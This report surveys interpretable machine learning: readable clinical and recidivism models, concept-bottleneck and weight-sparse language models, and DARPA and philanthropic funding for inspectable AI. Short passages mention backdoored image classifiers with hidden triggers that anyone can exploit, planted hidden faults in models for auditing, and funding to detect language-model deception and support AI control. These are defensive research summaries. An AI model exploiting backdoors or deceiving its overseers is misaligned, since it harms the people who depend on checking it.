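In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a readable rule-based model had learned from the project's data that asthma lowers the risk of death.

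The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered their death rate. The researchers chose logistic regression over a neural network because, although they knew how to correct the network's predictions for asthma, they didn't know what similar patterns it had learned, perhaps about pregnant women.

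Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem using records of 14,199 patients and a GA2M with 46 single-variable curves and 10 pairwise terms. They also predicted which patients of a large hospital would need to return within 30 days. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

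| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| LogitBoost (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |

The two opaque models each combine many decision trees. The GA2M did best on pneumonia and nearly tied for first on hospital readmission. The table omits neural networks, but the original neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia data, only slightly more than the GA2M did.

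Doctors can also follow a prediction by hand. Being 86 adds about 0.35 to the total for pneumonia, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the patient is otherwise average, the total is at least −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, a risk of at least about 30%.

The GA2M also learned the asthma pattern, but asthma has its own term, which doctors can see and either set to zero or change so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The team also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason. The original project had missed both patterns.

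In a later talk, Caruana (2022) said the unrepaired model was good for health insurers but not for deciding on treatment. Repairing it would probably lower its AUC on the hospitals' records, because patients with asthma did die less often in them. Someone choosing by test accuracy alone would therefore pick the more dangerous version.

### A rule list that matched COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its owner keeps the method secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether a short rule list could do as well. Using records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, they predicted who would face a new charge within two years. Their program, CORELS, learned from nine tenths of the records and tried its list on the rest, and repeated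 this ten times with a different tenth held back. In seven of the ten runs it found these rules, though not always in this order:

- If the person is 18–20 and male, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

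On average, the lists from the ten runs made correct predictions for 66.5% of the people left out of training, and COMPAS did so for 66.0%. The difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. Eight other learning methods, including random forests, did not differ significantly in accuracy either.

CORELS had an advantage over COMPAS because it learned from the same county's records, whereas experts designed COMPAS without machine learning. Rudin also thinks COMPAS would be readable if it were not secret, so the tie with COMPAS is better evidence about the value of secrecy than about the value of complexity. The tie with random forests supports her second step more strongly. Still, all these methods were wrong about roughly one person in three, and readability does not make a prediction reliable enough to justify keeping someone in jail.

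A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 answers, and if clerks get 1% of them wrong, only about 27% of forms (0.99¹³⁰) will be free of errors.

Finding the list is much harder than using it. Angelino and colleagues estimate that trying every list of up to ten rules, with 122 possible conditions, would take 21 million years. CORELS takes about a minute. It keeps track of the best complete list so far and drops a partial list as soon as its errors and rule penalties exceed the best list's total. Adding rules at the end cannot undo those errors, so the program can ignore every longer list that begins the same way.

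### Why accurate simple models often exist

The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accuracy generally requires complexity. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that the simple models Breiman had in mind were probably linear models and decision trees from a 1984 program, which chose branches by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best tree.

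She builds her reply on another of Breiman's ideas, the Rashomon effect. He named it after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes, because many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as:

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

F contains all the models under consideration, L is a model's error on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the smallest error, and θ is the extra error allowed. If the bank's best model misclassifies 20% of past applicants and the bank accepts up to one percentage point more, the set contains every model in F that misclassifies at most 21% of them.

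A large set is more likely to include a readable model. If 1% of 100,000 models are in the set, a random sample of 526 models has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them. But readable models are not a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial. Their more general result assumes that every complex model has a simpler one close to it, and that a small change in a model's predictions causes only a small change in its error. If no simple model is close to the complex ones, even a very large set might contain no readable model.

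Rudin thinks many different models are often about equally accurate because outcomes are noisy. Two applicants with identical records may behave differently because one later falls ill. No model can predict this from the records, and a complex one may fit such accidents as if they were patterns. Simpler models then do about as well on new cases.

Nobody can check in advance whether the set contains a readable model that will do well on new cases. As a rule of thumb, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms to see whether they perform similarly. If they do, the set is probably large and searching for a readable model is worth the effort. The test can mislead, because all the algorithms may have missed the same pattern.

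A large set of equally accurate models has a disadvantage for the people they are used to assess, because the models may give the same person different predictions. In the other three runs, CORELS added a rule that predicted a new charge for people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences, for whom the list above predicts none. Rudin regards having a choice of models as an advantage because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them, but a bank could also pick the one whose reasons would embarrass it least.

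### Recent comparisons

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand, then more than 15 years old, that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data sets. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the task.

The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN. These are neural networks trained in advance on large collections of artificial tables. Given a real table, they use the rows with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of the other rows, usually without further training. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), researchers still understand very little about how these models make their predictions.

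Tabular foundation models are often more accurate than boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and are the strongest conventional method for tables. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical gain at 2–4 percentage points. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores on 49 data sets of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, on 13 of 14 data sets about loan defaults. Results on medical data were more mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) found small gaps in both directions on eight data sets, and XGBoost led on the two intensive-care collections, by 0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759.

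These results don't test Rudin's claim directly, because boosted trees are opaque too. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) also tried logistic regression, which had an AUC of 0.852 on breast-cancer data, compared with 0.886 for the best version of TabPFN and 0.773 for XGBoost. On wine data, every method scored 1.000. These are two of the benchmark's 74 data sets, so they illustrate how much the ranking can vary but not which method is better on average. Logistic regression also represents readable models poorly, because it allows only straight lines. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones, but lose accuracy when outcomes depend on complicated combinations of inputs.

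Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems because they can't. The lending results count against that stronger claim, since defaults are noisy and CatBoost was the best conventional method in the comparison. However, a method can win on 13 data sets by small margins. If a bank with 10,000 applicants lost two percentage points of accuracy by choosing a readable model, it would make 200 more wrong decisions. It would have to weigh these against faults like the asthma rule, which it might never find in an opaque model.

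One compromise is to make only part of the network readable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the network's last step so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. On 55 data sets, this performed about as well as existing tabular foundation models. A bank using this method could tell an applicant that it refused her loan mainly because of, say, twelve earlier borrowers, nine of whom had defaulted. It still could not explain why the network treated those borrowers as similar to her.

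### Images, sound and language

Rudin's claim of equal accuracy covers inputs that each mean something on their own, such as an applicant's age. The brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, so a rule such as "if pixel 4,012 is dark, diagnose pneumonia" would be readable but useless. A model for images or sound has to build concepts from raw inputs, and deep networks do this much better than simple models.

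A second reason is that image recognition involves little noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a complex model is less likely to overfit to random variation. Rudin also classes language as low-noise, which is less convincing. Many different words can follow the same sentence, so predicting the next word is a noisy problem, yet huge networks do it far better than simple models. Language seems instead to violate the assumption that every complex model has a simple one close to it.

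Chaofan Chen and colleagues designed a partly readable network for classifying images. Its last layer compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. For example, it classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow if the bird's head and throat resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they are based on. The comparison is part of how the network classifies the image, unlike a saliency map. But an ordinary deep network still determines what counts as similar, so a person can see which head was matched without knowing whether the match relied on shape, colour or background.

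### Too many readable parts

The GA2M that predicts hospital readmissions has more than 4,000 terms. Each one is easy to read, but Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that experts cannot carefully examine so many. Instead, they show the terms that contributed most to an individual patient's prediction. For one patient at very high risk, the top two were the total number of hospital stays, which was 40, and the number in the past year, which was 19.

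This works for single decisions but leaves an auditor with much the same problem an opaque model would. A dangerous pattern about a rare condition affects few patients, so it could rank near the bottom of a list of terms sorted by their effect on overall accuracy. Sorting by the largest effect on any single patient, which the team also suggests, would make it easier to find.

Rudin prefers much smaller models because people can keep only about five to nine things in mind at once. By that standard, even the pneumonia model is too large to grasp as a whole. Reducing it to nine terms would probably make it less accurate. People can also miss the faults of a small model, as the experiment with apartment prices showed.

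### Readable inputs can still be proxies

Angelino and colleagues at first allowed CORELS to use race, but none of its best lists did, so they left race out of their main comparison. The lists still wrongly predicted a new charge for black defendants much more often than for white ones, as COMPAS did. The researchers suggest that this is because black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more past crimes, an average of 4.4 against 2.6 for white defendants. If the police charge black people more readily for the same conduct, both the number of past crimes and the new charges that the lists predict partly measure policing.

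Nobody could discover this by reading the list, since "more than three prior offences" doesn't mention race. An auditor has to compare the errors for each group, as she would with an opaque model. The list then helps her find the cause, because only age, sex and prior offences can be responsible. *FlagGAM* (2026) presents a readable model for uses such as credit screening, and warns that the rules the model learns may reflect bias or faulty measurements.

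If the bank's model were a rule list with a rule based on past addresses, the auditor could ask the bank to remove that rule. But Caruana and colleagues point out that removing an input and retraining a model changes the effects of correlated inputs. Another input, such as the branch where the applicant applied, could then serve as a stand-in for race, so the auditor would have to compare approval rates again after each removal.

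## Can a large language model be built so that people can read it?

Researchers have built language models that people can partly read, but none of them has come close to the most capable ordinary models. Because short rule lists handle language poorly, researchers keep the neural network and try to make part of it readable. They may force it to express its output in named concepts, remove most of its connections so that people can follow the rest, or divide the work among separate, labelled parts.

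### Concept bottlenecks

Unlike a probe, which may find a concept the network never uses, a concept bottleneck makes the output depend on named concepts. According to Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey, Koh and colleagues first formalised the design in 2020. It works in two steps:

1. A neural network reads the input and estimates how strongly each named concept is present, from 0 to 1.
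2. A second model, often a simple weighted sum, calculates the output from these estimates alone.

Suppose the bank's network reads an applicant's letters and bank statements, and the second model calculates:

score = 50 + 40 × stable income − 30 × heavy debts

An applicant with 0.2 for stable income and 0.9 for heavy debts scores 50 + 8 − 27 = 31. The loan officer can see that debts cost her 27 points. Training requires examples with labels for both the concepts and the outcome, and minimises:

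error in the output + λ × error in the concepts

The model loses any information that the chosen concepts don't cover. If nobody listed "recent illness", the second model cannot take it into account, and its predictions may be less accurate. Hybrid models avoid this loss with a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that the second model also receives. CB-LLM, a language-model version from 2025, uses a side channel and trains it not to contain the named concepts. That stops the model from passing "heavy debts" through the side channel instead of the bottleneck, but a reader still doesn't know what the side channel contains.

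A second problem, called leakage, is that a concept's number can include information about something other than that concept. Suppose two applicants have identical debts, but the network gives "heavy debts" as 0.9 for the one from a poor district and 0.8 for the other. Their scores differ by three points because of their addresses, but the explanation, though its arithmetic is correct, attributes the whole difference to debts. Training can encourage this, because the district helps to predict the outcome and only the second term of the formula penalises the distortion.

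### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs scaled this design to 8 billion weights. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), says the model can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts people understand and to its training data. The company published the details in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (June 2026), and all the figures below are its own, taken from that paper. Outsiders can run the model and test its explanations, but cannot easily repeat the training because, according to Guide Labs, the release does not include the training code.

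No list of concepts existed for text on this scale, so Guide Labs made one. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage. A program then sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 33,732 concepts, and another model labeled about 11 billion passages of training text with those concepts.

Guide Labs also showed people the words most typical of a concept and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how well several names fitted those words. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts at most 2.72. This part of the study covered only 34 concepts. In an earlier part, with 100 concepts, 17% of responses rated the words as incoherent or noisy, so some concepts may not be meaningful to people.

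Steerling-8B computes its activations h much as other language models do, except that it fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing one token at a time. Just before the step that turns activations into token scores, it splits them into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The last step only multiplies and adds, so each part contributes separately to the score of every possible token. Up to 32 named concepts can contribute to a prediction, along with up to 128 unnamed ones, which the model develops on its own during training.

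The sum would be exact even if the concepts were named at random, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. Guide Labs acknowledges that the split could be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous" if the model relied mostly on the remainder. The company therefore switches the remainder off at random during training, so that the model cannot depend on it.

### How much do the named concepts explain?

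In the finished model, named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the contributions to token scores, ignoring plus and minus signs. The named concepts' share could be much smaller. For example, if named concepts contributed 2 to a score, unnamed concepts 5 and the remainder 1, concepts would account for about 88% of the total, but named concepts for only 25%. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* says the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", which is too strong because the remainder also contributes to predictions. Guide Labs tried leaving the remainder out, but kept it because performance dropped too much.

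People can name the other concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling and another for the word "you" in six languages. These names are post-hoc explanations, with the same risks as the labels on a sparse autoencoder's features.

Even a correctly named concept may describe the topic of an answer rather than the reason for it. In Guide Labs' own example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model recommends spreading the risk. The leading concepts include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address", which would fit the opposite advice almost as well. The layers that determined the advice come before the concepts and remain as opaque as in any other model. Guide Labs says it does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

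Steering gives a more direct test of whether the named concepts do any work. Using a late version from the main training run, Guide Labs added the direction of a concept to the activations and had a language model judge the resulting text. It compared this with simply putting the concept in the prompt:

| Method | Presence of the concept (0–2) | Quality of the text (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
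| concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Steering clearly changed the text, so at least some of the directions affect the model's output. But it made the writing worse, and about a third of the concepts never became active in the bottleneck, however strong the steering. Guide Labs attributed both problems to the absence of steering in the model's earlier training, and added short periods of it to the next stage.

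A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* argues that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The steering results partly answer this objection. Leakage is harder to rule out. Guide Labs tries to prevent it by replacing the model's concept estimates with the correct labels during training, so that the estimates cannot carry extra information. But users don't have these labels, so by the end of training the model has to rely on its own estimates, which can again leak information.

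In the last third of the main run, the named and unnamed parts began to contain overlapping information. Guide Labs revised the penalty against overlap, and the finished model scored better on the overlap measure than the company had expected from smaller models. But the measure detects only linear relationships between the two parts, and it cannot show whether "Risk and Danger" also stands for something else, such as a person's address.

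### What the bottleneck costs

The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's weights. Guide Labs trained pairs of smaller models, with and without the module, and concluded that it reduces performance only slightly and that the reduction does not grow with scale. If that holds, it is the most encouraging result for readable language models, but the largest of these paired runs used only about 1/250 of the computing power used for Steerling-8B. Also, in the smallest models the module was larger than the rest of the network, which hurt their performance and, as Guide Labs acknowledges, made the improvement with scale look steeper.

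There is no full-size version of Steerling-8B without the module, so Guide Labs compares the model with other developers' open models of similar size. It reports that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of theirs, although they used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models also differ in their data and training methods, so the gap does not measure how much making a model readable lowers its score.

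The model's scores are low in absolute terms. After the main training run, about three weeks on 320 chips, it answered 29.8% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%. A short trial of the next training stage raised this to 41.6%, but the model still solved only 5.5% of the problems on a programming test. Guide Labs blames the low scores on unsuitable training settings and too little mathematics and code in the data, not on the concepts. Labelling 11 billion passages adds to the cost of training, though a developer could reuse the labels.

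### Transformers with most weights at zero

A bottleneck leaves the earlier layers opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole computation readable. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to so many others that its role is hard to trace. The team trained small models in which most weights are zero, which is the same as having no connection. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a model has less scope to spread one concept over many neurons.

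The researchers trained the models only on Python code. They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other activation held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text. In Python, text that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. Suppose the model has read `print("hello`. In simplified numbers, two neurons in an early layer respond to the tokens as follows:

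| Token | Neuron A: is this a quotation mark? | Neuron B: which kind? |
|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 |
| `("` | 1 | 1 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 |

For a single quotation mark, neuron B's value would be −1. When the model reaches the end of the text, a later attention step finds the position where neuron A is active and copies neuron B's value from there. A positive value makes the double mark more likely, and a negative value makes the single mark more likely. The complete circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough to draw on one page.

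The circuit did the task almost perfectly by itself, and the full models performed far worse when the researchers removed such circuits. This is good evidence that the circuit performs the task, but not that its parts do nothing else. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. Only some of the parts kept the same meaning across all the training text.

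A second circuit provided a better test because the researchers could use it to predict the model's mistakes. The model has to close a list with either one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average passes a threshold. With one open bracket in ten tokens the average is 0.1, and with two it is 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two open brackets in 20 tokens also average 0.1, so the researchers predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as a simple one, and it did. They also correctly predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would cause a mistake. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models use a similar method.

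### What sparsity does not provide

Fewer connections make a network easier to trace, but someone still has to work out what each part means. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each one by hand. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other jobs. Some parts carried information in how strongly they were active, so an explanation that covers only when they are active is incomplete.

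The check with average values is also fairly lenient. A stricter check requires that swapping any two activations with the same supposed meaning leave the result unchanged. The circuits passed it for only some tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some further support. It tested single weights and found that a substantial share of the nonzero ones could be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

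Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. If Steerling-8B's three-week run needed that much more computing, it would take roughly 6 to 58 years on the same chips. The main reason is that AI chips are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and most of that work is wasted when a block has only scattered nonzero weights. Better software would reduce the extra computing, but the researchers think this kind of sparse model can never be as efficient as an ordinary one. They also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

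They therefore don't propose to replace leading models with sparse ones. One alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In an early experiment, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. A developer could in principle build a sparse partner for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, at a fraction of the cost of covering everything. The sparse partner would again be a post-hoc explanation, and someone would have to show that it was faithful to the ordinary model.

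### Models with separate, labelled parts

Many large language models are already modular in the sense that they are mixture-of-experts models. Each contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Gao, Meng and colleagues count this design as a route to readability because people can trace which experts each token passes through. But that path explains a refusal only if somebody knows what the experts on it do. Developers usually adopt the design to save computing power, so its success in large models is weak evidence that people can read them.

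Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, have parts with clearer roles. Each word in the vocabulary has several fixed vectors for its different senses, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the vectors for the words in the text. A reader might see that the financial sense of "bank" contributed to the next word. But the weights depend on the context, so the reader also needs to know how the model computed them.

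Neuro-symbolic models combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that a language model should have several checkpoints before each output. Each checkpoint should hold a value that people can understand without extra tools, and later steps should depend on that value. In Yang's example of a system that handles refund requests, a neural network could read the customer's message and fill in the reason, rules could turn the reason into an amount, and an employee could inspect or correct the amount before the system paid the customer.

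Yang thinks the single layer of concepts in a bottleneck is not enough, because it shows only one stage of a longer computation and cannot show which earlier step went wrong. The savings example supports this criticism. He also thinks it is impossible to make every part of a large model readable, because the model has to store far more concepts than it has dimensions. Recent evidence that most neurons in some language models have one main function makes this less certain than he suggests.

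His paper is a proposal, without a trained model. It therefore gives no size, no loss in performance and no training cost, and there is no evidence yet that the checkpoints would do the work in a general language model. Existing neuro-symbolic systems mostly have small networks and handle one kind of task. Yang names three obstacles to making them larger:

- A general model needs symbols for almost every subject. The Cyc project began writing such a system by hand in the 1980s and never covered everything.
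- Most existing systems follow a fixed sequence of steps, which suits refunds better than open conversation.
- Some knowledge doesn't fit rules. A program can check exactly whether a formula is valid, but whether two words are near-synonyms is a matter of degree.

Leakage can affect these models too. If the bank's network fills in "unstable income" partly because of the applicant's address, the discrimination happens before the rule that refuses her is applied, so people can read the rule and still not see it.

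### Measuring readability

Nobody can say which of these designs is the most readable, because researchers measure different things. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues count the connections in a circuit. Guide Labs measures, among other things, how much of a prediction passes through its concepts and how well each concept matches its name, as rated by a language model. The connection count and the share of a prediction that passes through concepts can both improve without people understanding the model any better. A circuit can become smaller because each part does several jobs, and the share can rise because unnamed concepts contribute more to it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that compact circuits do not capture everything people mean by interpretability.

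Measuring what inspectors can do with a model would be more useful. Researchers could plant the same hidden faults in a readable model and an ordinary one, then compare how many faults inspectors find in each. AuditBench planted hidden faults in ordinary models. Another fair test would be whether inspectors can predict a model's failures, as with the brackets.

### The distance to frontier models

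OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, about 22 times as many as Steerling-8B and thousands of times the number of nonzero weights in the readable sparse models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues hope to build a series of sparse models up to GPT-3's level of ability, which newer models surpassed years ago. They would use the sparse models to learn what kinds of circuit to look for in ordinary models.

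Concept bottlenecks are the closest to competing with ordinary models because they add little to the cost of training. To show that they can compete, a developer would have to train a large model with and without the bottleneck on the same data, show that the named concepts alone carry most of each prediction, and let outsiders test for leakage. Even then, the bottleneck would explain only the last step, so the model would need more bottlenecks in earlier layers, each of which might reduce performance. Sparse models would need different chips or a less scattered pattern of zeros. They would also need automatic tools for labelling circuits, since a person cannot spend a day on every circuit of a large model. Neuro-symbolic models first need a working general version that someone can measure.

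A bank may not need a frontier model to sort applications. A small readable model could extract a few facts from an applicant's documents, and the bank could decide by applying a short list of rules to those facts. The bank would lose little if the small model extracted the facts accurately, and it could check the model's accuracy on documents its staff had already read.

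## Who pays for inspectable AI, and what has the money bought?

The US government, philanthropists, private investors and the companies that build the leading models all pay for research on inspectable AI. Most of the money announced in 2026 is for tools that examine existing models, and much less is for systems built to be readable. An earlier military programme, which ended in 2021, paid for both. It produced some useful tools for finding faults, but no kind of explanation that works for every user.

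### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, ran its explainable AI (XAI) programme from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes the aim as AI systems that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust, so a good explanation should also show users when not to rely on a system. The agency's August 2016 briefing for bidders, which DARPA (2025) has kept online, lists questions that users of opaque systems could not answer, such as "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" The intended users included intelligence analysts who receive software recommendations and operators who send out autonomous vehicles.

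Eleven teams developed explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. The developers could build inherently interpretable models, alter deep networks to produce explanations as well as predictions, or fit a simpler model to an opaque one, as LIME does.

Two known awards differ about tenfold. Charles River Analytics, which led a group of four organisations, received close to $8 million over four years to build explanations from causal models. Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017) reports an award of $808,450, also over four years, for work on how people explain things. If all eleven development teams had received as much as Charles River's, their contracts would have totalled about $88 million. This rough estimate is probably too high, since some teams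 were likely smaller.

Two of the original plans failed. The psychologists were supposed to turn theories of explanation into a working computer model, but this proved too ambitious, so they produced descriptive accounts instead. DARPA had also intended to test the teams' methods on common problems, but it let the teams choose a wide range of problems, which produced more varied evidence but made it hard to tell whose method was best.

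### What XAI found

DARPA's XAI programme began by assuming that the most accurate methods are the hardest to explain. DARPA illustrated this with a chart that put deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other, but labelled it "notional", so it showed an expectation rather than a measurement. Rudin rejects the assumption for data in tables, and some of the programme's own results are evidence against it for images.

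*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 presentation by Turek, the programme's manager, describes one of these results. A technique called Guided Zoom checks whether an image classifier relied on the same kind of evidence for a new photograph as it did in training, and can correct the classification if it did not. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains are small, and they don't require anyone to understand the classifier, because the software uses the explanation automatically.

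A second project, by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, gave radiologists example X-rays to explain how an algorithm had diagnosed a collapsed lung. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. They had learned something about the algorithm, which would help someone testing it, but the result does not show that they would make better diagnoses.

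The most useful result for inspectors came from Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers studied image classifiers sabotaged to give wrong answers in response to a hidden trigger. People using the team's tool could estimate what the trigger looked like and test their guess. As of September 2020, they did better than the available automatic detectors. The researchers also found that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker can exploit a sabotaged model.

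Across the programme, about 12,700 people took part in user studies. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the other 10,800 worked alone, many of them online. Turek drew several conclusions:

- People preferred systems that gave explanations.
- Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help.
- They helped more when the system was wrong, especially in unusual cases.
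- The effort of interpreting an explanation could itself make performance worse.
- Letting users give the system advice increased their trust more than explanations alone did.

The first and last conclusions concern what people like and trust, which can differ from what helps them. The third is more encouraging than the result of the later hospital experiment, in which explanations barely helped doctors given biased advice. Turek does not give the size of the effect. He attributes these conclusions to an evaluation report from May 2019, about halfway through the programme.

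XAI produced a public toolkit of code and papers and a better method for judging the design of user studies. Its managers concluded that different users need different explanations and that researchers still lacked simple, well-established measures of whether an explanation works. Most of Turek's examples involve images, so they show little about how to inspect the language models that have since become the main concern.

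### AI Forge

In July 2025 the American government's AI Action Plan called for DARPA to lead a new programme on interpretability, AI control (making systems reliably do what people intend) and robustness against deliberate attack. DARPA and the National Science Foundation developed the resulting programme, AI Forge, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI. They chose its research problems after a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies.

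DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's guide for universities, sets five challenges in interpretability:

1. Identify which mechanisms inside a model cause its decisions, and use them to predict how it will behave under stress.
2. Find out why a system failed after a long series of steps, without looking inside it.
3. Automate explanations, adapt them to different users and keep checking that they are true.
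4. Trace how an AI agent forms goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory.
5. Evaluate AI systems that do scientific research, even when they know more than the people judging them.

In its third challenge, DARPA admits that interpretability methods "do not currently scale". Specialists cannot explain every decision by hand, because a single circuit takes hours to understand. DARPA also warns that automated explanations could be fluent but unfaithful, leading people to trust a system too much. It therefore asks for the explanations to be verified continuously. This is harder than generating them, because nobody has a correct account of a large model to compare them with.

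The list defines interpretability broadly. The second challenge uses only black-box methods, and the fifth is mostly about judging scientific work. None of the five requires a model designed to be readable by people. A university could therefore win interpretability funding without examining a model's activations. Even so, a good black-box account of a failure may be more useful to an operator than a diagram of the network.

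The awards are modest. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the official notice to universities, lists awards of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" for projects of up to one year, and predicts several awards a year. According to *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, the first round was capped at $1.5 million per project, including salaries and overheads but not computing. As an illustration, if DARPA made ten awards of that size a year and spread them evenly over the three subjects, interpretability would receive about $5 million.

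The one-year limit suits work that adapts an existing method, such as a better probe for a particular kind of failure. It suits the first challenge less well, because that challenge asks for a general science of what causes a model's behaviour. XAI had four years but had to abandon its computer model of explanation. Universities can apply again about every six months, but a team that needs several years can't count on continued funding.

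AI Forge had produced no results by autumn 2026. In late August, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. DARPA's programme page still named no awards on 24 October, although it cited the nearly 130 responses to the June notice as proof of urgent national demand. The responses show that universities want the money, but they are weaker evidence that the research will succeed.

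DARPA's approach to the companies also creates a conflict of interest. The agency tells them that taking part will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Their engineers know where current tools fail, so their advice is valuable. But a company that helps choose the tests for its own products may prefer tests it expects to pass, so AI Forge will need independent evaluators if its results are to count as evidence about those companies' models.

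### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, has a narrower aim. In its 2026 call for proposals, it offered researchers between $300,000 and $1 million per project, over one to three years, to detect or reduce deception by language models. Researchers from any country could apply through universities and other non-profit research organisations, and could ask for access to computing instead of money to buy it. Overheads could take at most 10% of the grant. The deadline was 26 May 2026, with decisions due that summer.

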